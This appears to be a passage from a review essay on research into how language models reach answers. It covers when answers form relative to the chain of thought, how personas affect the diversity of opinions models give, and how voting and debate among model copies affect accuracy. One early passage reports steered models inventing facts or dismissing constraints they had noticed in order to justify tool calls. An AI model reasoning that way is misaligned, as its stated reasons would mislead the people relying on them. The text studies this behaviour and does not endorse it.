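The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not flip any decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool decision.

The two Qwen rows complicate the claim that the decision comes first. In three of the four columns, steering flipped roughly twice as many decisions with reasoning as without it. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, turning it off should have made little difference. The steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision, or the longer text may have given the steering more tokens to act on.

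Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on 161 of the decisions that flipped to a tool call, and in 156 of these the model invented facts or noticed a constraint and then dismissed it. For example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. It declined without steering, but with steering it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

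When steering flipped a decision away from a tool call, the model invented facts in only 4 of 88 cases. In 61, it hesitated at length or wavered between the two actions, and in the remaining 23 it argued fluently for not calling the tool. The evidence that reasoning justifies a steered decision is therefore strong for added calls and much weaker for removed ones.

### Interrupting the reasoning

A tester can also stop the model partway and ask for its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning. They inserted the marker that normally ends the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. This gives a series of answers, from A₀ with no reasoning to Aₙ with all of it. The last change comes at

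t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁.

If there is no such i, the model's answer never changed from the one it gave without reasoning. The table shows how often this happened in four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and in GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers ran at two levels of reasoning.

| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
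| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. That figure depends on the mix of tasks and probably on a smoothing step that ignores changes lasting only a few sentences. Without smoothing, and with the four tasks weighted equally, the answer changed on about 43% of questions. After its last change, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average.

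The later tokens may still raise the probability of the most likely option, say from 0.4 to 0.95, without changing which option it is, just as a framing can lower a model's confidence without changing its label. The model may also be checking an answer that is already correct, which leaves nothing to change. But using a probe to decide when to stop saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, so for these tasks much of the later text had little effect on the answer.

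The method shows what a model can answer without the rest of its reasoning, but not whether the model had already worked out that answer, because it may compute the answer only when the tester asks.

### Answers that take shape in the text

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that two Qwen 2.5 models rarely had the right answer to arithmetic problems before they began reasoning. He gave them 200 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and stopped them after each step. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 1.5% of the time with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with its full solution. The 7-billion-parameter model was also right 1.5% of the time with no reasoning, then 14% after three steps and 49% with its full solution.

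The models had a correct answer available after the first step in only 3.5% (3B) and 4.1% (7B) of the problems they eventually got right. These rates are uncertain because each is based on about four problems, and their intervals reach about 9% and 10%. Even at those upper limits, in most cases the models could not have been writing reasons for answers they already had.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used a probe to test whether a model's final answer could be detected before it finished reasoning. They built puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. Every candidate appears once in the same role, so the wording gives no hint. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles after writing its reasoning. The probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time before the reasoning began and 18.1% of the time halfway through,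 while guessing would give 18.0%.

A result at chance could mean that the answer isn't there or that the probe can't detect it. Han and colleagues tried larger probes at the same point, which memorized the training examples but did no better on new ones. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, provides more direct evidence that these puzzles need reasoning. It got 17.8% right when it answered directly, which is chance level, and 51.1% when it reasoned first.

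They also found that a probe can detect the next word rather than the verdict. Reasoning often names several candidates before rejecting them, and just before a name appears, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it. At the token before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same kind, trained to find the final answer at the same point, was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. A tester who sees an answer become readable could therefore conclude that the model has just settled on it, when the model is only about to write its name.

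This criticism applies mainly to probes placed inside the reasoning. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues took their readings before the model's first word, usually far from where the answer appears, so an upcoming mention of the answer is a less likely explanation for their results.

Han and colleagues also report a result that goes against their main finding. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the probe predicted the model's final answer more accurately than the next option it would mention, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore tracking the model's final answer rather than the correct one, though this doesn't show that the model's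 answer could no longer change.

Medical questions fall in between. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions from a larger DeepSeek model. To test whether the trained model chose an answer first and added the reasoning afterward, they cut off its solutions after each step, added "The answer is (" and read the probabilities of the four options.

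Before any reasoning, the original model gave the option it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.75. After training, this fell to 0.64. On average, that option took a lasting lead of at least 50 percentage points over the others at step 1.35 before training and at step 1.69 after it. Because training made the model commit later, Jiang and colleagues reject the simple account in which the answer comes first. But the trained model's solutions had about seven steps, so its answer was still typically settled within the first two. The average may also combine many answers that were fixed from the start with a few that were fixed late.

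Training is a much larger intervention than a prompt, but its effect on the same model shows that verdicts can improve while the reasons given for them get worse. Training raised the model's accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, from 74.7% to 84.4%. The share of its reasoning steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after training, with estimated error rates of 27.4% before and 40.7% after. Even on questions that both versions answered correctly, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

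### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement varies with the type of task. Models could usually choose a tool or judge a social act without writing anything first, but they rarely had the answer to a word problem or a rule puzzle before they started writing. This is plausible because a model may recall that an act is rude, but an arithmetic problem requires it to carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

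The answer format exaggerates the contrast between multiple-choice and numeric questions in the interruption tests from Datta and colleagues. A random guess on a four-option question matches the final answer a quarter of the time, while a guessed number almost never does. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the model's early answers to both kinds of question were equally uninformed.

Difficulty also matters within a task. Datta and colleagues found more changes of answer on harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Even there, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change. Han and colleagues note that *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026), which had earlier reported early answers, used easy multiple-choice questions. Most of the models tested here have fewer than 10 billion parameters. A problem that is hard for a small model may be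 simple recall for a large one, so these results can't be carried over to current frontier models.

The methods also measure different things. On MMLU questions, the probe used by Han and colleagues predicted Qwen3.5-4B's final answer before any reasoning 26.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Datta and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to answer similar four-option questions without reasoning, its answer matched the final one on at least 59% of them. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the probe missed information the model already had, or that the model works out the answer only when prompted to give it.

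Removing a model's reasoning can change its answer even when it didn't need the reasoning. Cox and colleagues took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, which they count as evidence that the models didn't need the reasoning. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% of the answers changed. But when the prompt asked for only the answer, this model was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 89.0% with reasoning. Answering without reasoning should therefore have changed at most a quarter of its correct answers, so the dots themselves probably caused many of the changes.

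### Does an early answer resist framing?

If framing works mainly by changing the reasoning, it should change verdicts more on tasks where the reasoning produces the answer than on tasks where the model can recall the answer at once. For example, a skeptical prompt should change the verdict on a multi-step argument about bus lanes more than the verdict on the date of a battle. The experiments above altered activations, cut the reasoning short or planted errors in it. They did not compare a neutral prompt with a skeptical one, so they provide only indirect evidence about this prediction.

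The evidence from framing is mixed. Longer reasoning widened the effect of personas for some judges in *SLMJury* but not for others, and Grok 4.1's moral verdicts varied less across wordings with reasoning than without. Both comparisons turned reasoning on or off for a fixed set of questions, without separating the questions that needed reasoning from those that didn't.

The anachronism questions show that an answer a model settles on early can still change. The probe could predict these answers almost perfectly before the reasoning, and reasoning hardly improved accuracy. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers. So a model may not need its reasoning to answer a question, but may still follow that reasoning when it implies the opposite answer. Opposite answers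 can also follow nearly the same reasoning, as with the documents about obscure people.

The most important factor may be whether the text states a conclusion. Garcia gave models a solution to an arithmetic problem and varied its reasoning and its last line separately. The table shows how often two models then gave the correct answer.

| Solution given to the model | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
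| Correct reasoning, correct last line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, correct last line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong last line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong last line | 2% | 4.7% |

Both models mostly followed the stated answer, whatever the steps before it implied. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question. Larger models followed a wrong answer at the end much less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%.

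A skeptical prompt might not change a small model's verdict if the reasoning lists objections but still ends with "on balance, the survey supports the claim". The verdict would be more likely to change if the doubtful tone led the model to write "the evidence is insufficient" just before its answer. This is an inference from arithmetic problems, where the conclusion is a single number that is easy to copy. Garcia found a similar tendency on 150 common-sense questions with answers in words, where a model followed the wrong conclusion 76% of the time.

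In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues changed the content of a model's reasoning with little effect on its answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate in a puzzle, they replaced its activations at one layer with activations from just before it named a different candidate. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. A framing that changes which alternatives a model mentions could have equally little effect on its verdict. However, a persona can affect every sentence of the reasoning, while the swap changed only one mention.

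How early an answer can be predicted is also a poor guide to how hard it is to change. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the When2Call decisions of both their models with high accuracy before any reasoning, yet steering flipped 49% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and only 11% to 21% of GLM-Z1-9B's. The same multiple of a steering direction may push one model less than another, so this isn't a clean comparison of how hard the decisions were to change. Still, the difference in flip rates could not have been predicted from the early readings alone.

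A direct test would need to compare recalled and reasoned answers that the model ends up giving with equal confidence. Questions that need reasoning are often the ones on which the model is initially undecided, and Huang and Zhang found that undecided answers move most under pressure from a user. Framing could therefore have a larger effect on these questions because the model starts out undecided, even if the written reasoning plays no part.

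The tester can then separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reasons by swapping the reasoning between prompts. Suppose the model judges the bus lanes under a neutral prompt and under "Be skeptical", with a chain of thought each time. The tester places the skeptical reasoning under the neutral prompt and the neutral reasoning under the skeptical prompt, and asks for a verdict in each case. The framing works through the written reasons if the verdict changes with the reasoning, but has a more direct effect if the verdict changes with the prompt whichever reasoning is present. The tester should remove any sentence that states a conclusion from both sets of reasoning, or the model may simply copy it.

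## Do personas and requests for variety widen the range of opinions a model gives?

People also use framing to collect a range of opinions. A city deciding whether to build more bus lanes might ask a model to answer as a cyclist, a shopkeeper and a taxi driver, or ask it for ten different answers. The ten answers may all say that bus lanes shorten commutes, just in different words. They may also give ten separate arguments that all favor the lanes, or take both sides so cautiously that they sound nothing like what ten residents would say.

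### Wording, arguments, positions and conviction

Variety of wording is the easiest kind to measure, by counting distinct words and short phrases across replies, but it is not a reliable measure of other kinds of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. When the models wrote short stories, one training route raised the score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80. But the average distance in meaning between stories, computed from numerical representations of the texts, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

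Distance in meaning doesn't show whether two replies disagree, since the opposite answers about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki came with reasoning that scored as very similar. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared arguments more directly. A model extracted the main argument from each essay, then judged whether pairs of arguments on the same question substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, the model agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

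An argument is unique if no other argument in its group overlaps with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compare groups at the same sample size m:

U_m = average over i of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that argument i has no match in a random sample of m arguments that includes it. If nine people write essays and one argument overlaps with exactly one other, that argument counts as unique in half of the samples of five that include it.

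A tester can measure positions by having a judge model label each essay as supporting or opposing a proposal, or by having the tested model fill in a survey and computing how far apart the answers are. Strength of opinion needs a separate label, such as strong or weak support, because the essays can split evenly between the two sides and still argue only weakly for either.

### Asking for several different answers

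Kim, Chang and colleagues used 1,039 essays from 195 debates in a New York Times series. In each debate, invited writers answered a contested question. The researchers put the same questions to GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models.

When the prompt contained only the question, the models gave similar answers. The researchers took the most representative main argument from each model's answers, and only 3.4% of these were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically advised people to keep the hygiene that prevents disease and stop pursuing total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted only one typical answer per model but every human essay. The 3.4% therefore shows that the five models'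 typical answers agree, but it doesn't measure how much one model's answers vary.

The researchers then asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one reply, and to vary the central claims and supporting arguments as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The request produced different arguments, and Gemini's varied more than the human writers' did.

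Even so, a typical model's set matched only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. Gemini's unique rate was 37 points above GPT's, but its coverage of the human arguments was at most 5 points higher than any other model's. The additional variety therefore consisted mostly of arguments that no human writer in the debate had made, such as the claim that sterilization isolates people from one another. Pooling the five models, which gave about five times as many essays, raised coverage to 73.9%. The pool matched 98.1% of the arguments made by several human writers and 67.8% of those made by only one.

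Covering only half of the human arguments is weak evidence that a model's range is narrower than people's, because a second group of people might not cover more. Only about 35% of the human arguments overlapped with an argument by any of up to four other writers in the same debate. If a second panel resembled the first, it would cover little more than a third of the first panel's arguments. This estimate is rough, and it could be too low if the editors chose writers who would disagree with one another.

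In the 97 debates with two clear sides, the researchers also labeled the position of each essay and how strongly it took that position.

| | Human writers | Models, question only | Models, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the proposal | 49.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Takes a strong stance on either side | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

Asking for variety removed the models' tilt toward supporting the proposal but closed only about a quarter of the gap in conviction. The balance between sides is an average over all debates, so some sets of essays may still have contained only one side. The labels for strength are also uncertain, because one researcher checked just 20 essays and agreed with the judge model on 70% of them.

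In another condition, close to a persona prompt, the researchers gave the model a human writer's main argument, an anonymized biography and the tone of the essay, and asked it to write from that person's perspective. In 16 debates where enough human writers and models shared a main argument, the researchers compared the supporting reasons. Of the human writers' reasons, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% for models given only the question, 22.9% for models asked for variety, and 18.4% on average when one model wrote as different people. With the main argument fixed, a new biography and tone added some new reasons, but far fewer than a new human writer did. The models also tended to cite general support, such as unnamed research, while people more often cited a specific case, such as Hurricane Sandy.

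### How much detail does a persona need?

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) varied the amount of detail in personas while keeping the people the same. Seven chat models from seven companies answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, on topics such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Each model answered each question 20 times, once as each of 20 fictional people. The least detailed prompts gave only an occupation, as in "You are an elementary school teacher." The next levels added a name, age, race, gender and location, then education, income, religion and politics, and finally a life story of about 150 words. For comparison, the models also answered with no persona.

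A separate model extracted the opinions from each reply, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them. The one-sentence description of an occupation increased this distance the most, raising it on at least 81 of the 100 questions for every model, assuming no ties. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location then reduced the distance for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-mini, and details about income, religion and politics had almost no effect. The life story increased it slightly in all seven models. The average distance was 13.6% greater with the longest persona than with none.

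Yao also grouped the opinions into clusters of similar statements. With samples of equal size, the longest personas produced 46% more clusters than no persona. But they reduced the number of opinions per question from 338 to 204, so the increase in clusters is smaller than 46% for someone who collects 20 replies either way.

Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a broad range of associations, while demographic details evoke stereotypes, but the experiment didn't test this. A teacher persona may also talk about schools and a farmer persona about farms, which would spread the opinions over more subjects without creating any disagreement. Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward off-topic or implausible opinions.

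Telling models to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. This seems to contradict *Argument Collapse*, where asking for variety worked. The likely reason for the difference is that Yao's models wrote each reply in a separate call, without access to the others, so each reply could cover the same few perspectives. The models in *Argument Collapse* wrote the whole set in one reply and could make each essay differ from the previous ones. Another of Yao's results fits this explanation. Showing a model its earlier answer and asking what other thoughts it had increased variety in every model, even without a persona.

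Separate calls also produce little variety in simpler tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. A user who wants ten different answers is therefore better off asking for them in one call, or showing the model its earlier answers.

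### A thousand personas on a personality test

A set of personas can differ more in their opinions without resembling a human population more closely. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, political ideology and hobbies. Eight models answered a personality questionnaire as these personas, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. Most were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

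The first measure, coverage, is the share of people who had at least one persona within a small region around their answers. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the eight models. The second measures clustering, and is about 0.5 for points spread at random and close to 1 for tight clusters. It was 0.57 for the human answers and 0.65 to 0.91 for seven of the models. The third is an estimate of how many independent dimensions the answers vary along. It was 14.4 for people and 4.6 to 7.3 for the same seven models. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, varied along more dimensions than people did (22.3) but had the lowest coverage, so most of its variety lay outside the human range. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 brought the models little closer to the human pattern.

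Xiao and colleagues call this "persona collapse", but on the personality test the models exaggerated their personas at least as much as they ignored them. The profiles set each of five personality traits to low, neutral or high. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low settings differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, while human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. A model that follows three-level labels this strictly will produce separate clusters, so the researchers' descriptions probably caused some of the clustering. They may not have caused all of it, because Qwen3-32B also formed clusters when given the human participants' profiles.

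The personas had little influence on a second task, in which the models rated 131 moral scenarios. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings, and in Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating on 17 scenarios. Many personas also agreed closely on the hate-speech labels. Without human ratings of the moral scenarios, we can't tell how much difference politics should have made.

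The researchers then looked at models with extra training in role-play. CoSER-Llama-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B, and HER-32B from Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate the stage between Qwen3-32B and HER-32B. The table includes the effective number of answer options in use, 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each option. It is 1 if all personas choose the same option and 5 if they use all five equally.

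| Model | Coverage of human answers | Options used, personality | Options used, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| People | 1.00 | 3.69 | |

On the personality test, role-play training lowered coverage at every step, so it did not undo the collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle rating for 83.7% of its answers. On the moral scenarios, however, CoSER-Llama-8B and HER-32B used more of the scale than the models they started from, though some of that spread may be noise. When each persona wrote three introductions, differences between personas accounted for only 28% of the variation in CoSER-Llama-8B's language and 22% in HER-32B's. The rest came from differences among introductions by the same persona.

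### Personas in a group discussion

Personas changed the stated positions far more in a survey about public policy. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes groups of five model agents that discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy and healthcare. Before and after two rounds of discussion, each agent ranked several policies and rated its agreement with a list of considerations (statements of values or arguments about the topic). A group's diversity is the average distance between its members' answers.

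The main study ran 1,980 sessions with 11 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Before discussion, the groups had a diversity of about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for human participants. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and a temperature of zero, so we should expect them to be similar. Groups that mixed models from different companies are more informative, but still reached only about 9.5.

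Flechtner then ran a pilot of 60 discussions with personas, using three topics and two models. For each topic, Flechtner sorted the human participants into five clusters by the considerations they agreed with, and turned each cluster's views into a value profile for one agent's system prompt. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure.

Some of this increase follows from the design, because the profiles described the same survey considerations that the agents then rated. An agent that just repeated its prompt would therefore differ from the others. The agents may also have exaggerated the differences between people, as on the personality test, though the human figure is an average over 12 topics and the pilot covered only three of them.

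The table shows how much agreement within the groups changed during the discussions.

| Agreement on | Agents with personas | Human participants, same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations | +0.066 (p = 0.039) | +0.077 |
| Policy preferences | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.104 |

Human participants moved closer together on both considerations and policies, and more so on policies. The agents moved closer on considerations, by nearly as much as people did, but not on policies. Flechtner describes this as the reverse of the human pattern and concludes that models tend to adjust their considerations to match their preferences. The results don't establish that preferences shaped the considerations, because the agents may have accepted each other's points while keeping their own rankings.

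The two changes also may not differ, since effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one nonsignificant result. Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory. If the pattern holds in a larger test, it would mean that discussion changed the considerations, which resemble reasons, but not the policy rankings, which resemble verdicts.

### What narrows the range?

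Post-training is the cause with the best experimental support. Karouzos and colleagues could observe it directly because Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check. The researchers generated 16 outputs for each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

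| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Preference training did narrow the Instruct model's outputs, but the largest losses of variety came earlier, when the models learned to imitate examples. Karouzos and colleagues point to the source of the examples, since the Think model learned from only two other models and the Instruct model from a wider mix. This is plausible, but two training routes are too few to establish it, and they differ in other ways, such as Instruct starting from the fine-tuned Think model. Fine-tuning on examples also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found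 that it can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to the target.

On a set of prompts about contested values, the Think route lost 78% of the base model's variety. Some of the lost variety may have been irrelevant text rather than opinions, since the base model often wrote worse answers. The Think model's answers also still tended to contradict one another, which could reflect either a real range of positions or inconsistency. Switching off its written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss probably comes from the trained parameters rather than the answer format.

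Preference training may favor common opinions. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers during this training. In 66% to 75% of debates, the reward models scored essays with shared arguments higher than essays with unique ones. The researchers did not train a language model on these scores to see whether its range of opinions narrowed.

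Shared training data is a common explanation for why different companies' models give similar answers, and Flechtner suggests it as the reason for the low diversity of the mixed groups. Models from different companies do converge on the same arguments, but this is only indirect evidence. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different texts. The initial training data can't fully explain why a single model's answers vary so little, because Olmo's base model learned from the same data and its answers varied much more. Post-training could also make different developers' models more similar, since the example answers used to post-train Olmo came from other developers' models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1.

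Stereotyping can make a model's personas from the same group more alike. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write self-descriptions as people from 15 groups, each defined by gender and race or ethnicity. Descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most alike and contained the most words typical of their group. Words such as "heritage" and "resilience" recurred for several of the nonwhite groups.

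The researchers also changed how the prompt conveyed the same identity. Replacing "a Hispanic woman" with a name such as "Ms. Garcia" reduced the number of typical words in all five models. So did presenting the identity through interview answers instead of an instruction. Both changes also increased variety in meaning, though not consistently in Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B. Because only the wording changed, this is good experimental evidence that a label can trigger stereotypes more than another cue for the same identity does.

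Better wording doesn't guarantee varied positions. When Llama 3.3 70B answered multiple-choice opinion questions as the personas, it gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. In those cases, asking a persona the same question a hundred times would nearly always produce the same answer, whereas real people from any one group disagree.

How a prompt conveys a persona also affects how much a model's answers differ between personas. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of conveying a user's gender, age or ethnicity, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations. The personas described the user, and the model kept its own role. Across seven models, average answers correlated strongly between methods, but the differences between groups varied, and explicit statements tended to produce larger differences.

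In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a question when the prompt included no persona. When the prompt stated the user's gender in the third person, the model said "yes" only to the nonbinary user. When the user stated it in the first person, the model said "no" to everyone, and when the prompt gave a name instead, it said "yes" only to the man. A tester who used only one of these prompts could find a different gap between the groups, or none, depending on which prompt they chose. To find out whether a model gives a cyclist and a taxi driver different answers about bus lanes, a tester should describe each person in several ways and check that the answers differ more between the two people than between descriptions of the same person.

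## Does a panel of differently prompted copies judge better than one?

A city that has asked a model to answer as a cyclist, a shopkeeper and a taxi driver may want to combine the three answers into one verdict. Combining answers helps when the judges make different mistakes. If one judge overestimates the effect of the bus lanes and another underestimates it, their errors partly cancel in the average, but any error they share remains. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share many mistakes whatever roles they play.

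### Counting independent judges

Error correlation measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. It is 0 if one judge's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if the errors rise and fall together exactly. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same error correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

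σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent judges it would be σ² / n, so the panel is worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If r is 0.8, ten copies count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2 judges. If r is 0.3, they count as about 2.7. Both values of r are illustrative. Adding copies soon stops helping much, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. With r at 0.8, even a thousand copies count as less than 1.25 judges. The formula applies to averages of scores or probabilities, not majority votes, but shared mistakes limit those too.

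The judges' reasons don't appear in the formula. Suppose ten copies all put the probability that the bus lanes worked at 0.9, and each gives a different reason. If the lanes didn't work, all ten are wrong by 0.9, and so is their average. r is therefore the same as if all ten had given the same reason. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) report in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that forecasts from leading models are highly correlated, but they note that this correlation is between the probabilities and that the reasoning behind them may differ.

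However, a lower correlation between the copies' errors does not always make the panel better. If ten copies each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error in their average has a variance of 0.82. If each copy then gets a persona that adds independent random error, also with a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 0.4 and the effective number rises from 1.2 to 2.2, but the variance of the average's error rises to 0.92. The effective number rises even though the panel is less accurate because it compares the panel with one of its own members, and the personas made each member less accurate.

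A fair test of personas therefore compares their combined verdict with the combined verdict from repeated runs of a neutral prompt. Iadisernia and Camassa ran nearly this test with simulated economists and found that personas did not improve accuracy.

### What a vote among copies can remove

Some of a copy's errors are random, and others are mistakes the model makes nearly every time. Taking a vote among copies removes much of the random error. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the benefit using five copies of a small open model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. It also tested debate, in which each copy saw all the answers from the previous round before answering again. The table shows average accuracy.

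| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

A panel of copies can thus judge better than one copy, even if every copy gets the same prompt. But the gain has a limit, because a larger panel comes closer to always choosing the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and each of two others 30% of the time. A large panel will nearly always be right if the 40% answer is correct, and nearly always wrong if it isn't.

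Prompting the copies differently would improve the panel's judgment only if it made the right answer more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong, without making it less likely on others. A persona that changes the model's reasons but not its most likely answer can't do that.

### Does it help if the copies debate?

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results of debate with a mathematical model. Each copy has a certain amount of weight spread over the possible answers, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the weight. When it sees the group's answers, it adds one unit of weight for each. Say a copy has total weight A and believes in the right answer to degree p. It then sees m answers, each of which is right with average probability p. Its expected new belief is

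(pA + pm) / (A + m) = p.

With A = 10, p = 0.6 and m = 5, the copy sees three right answers on average, and (6 + 3)/15 is again 0.6. The belief may rise to 11/15 or fall to 6/15 in a particular debate, but its average over many debates stays at 0.6. A process with this property is called a martingale.

Debate can make a panel's vote less accurate even when the copies' average accuracy stays the same. Voting helps because the copies make different random errors, and debate tends to bring the copies into agreement. If they all end up agreeing and are no more accurate on average than before, the vote is only as accurate as one copy.

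The experiments fit this account only in part. Most of the gap between voting and debate for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate lowered that to 76%. After three rounds, accuracy was 67%, below the 81% of a single copy, so debate was harmful there rather than neutral. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% after two rounds of debate. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

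The proof depends on symmetry, meaning that a copy's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it sees. It also assumes that a copy only counts answers. A copy that could recognize a good argument would give more weight to the answer that argument supports, so its expected belief in the right answer could rise. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

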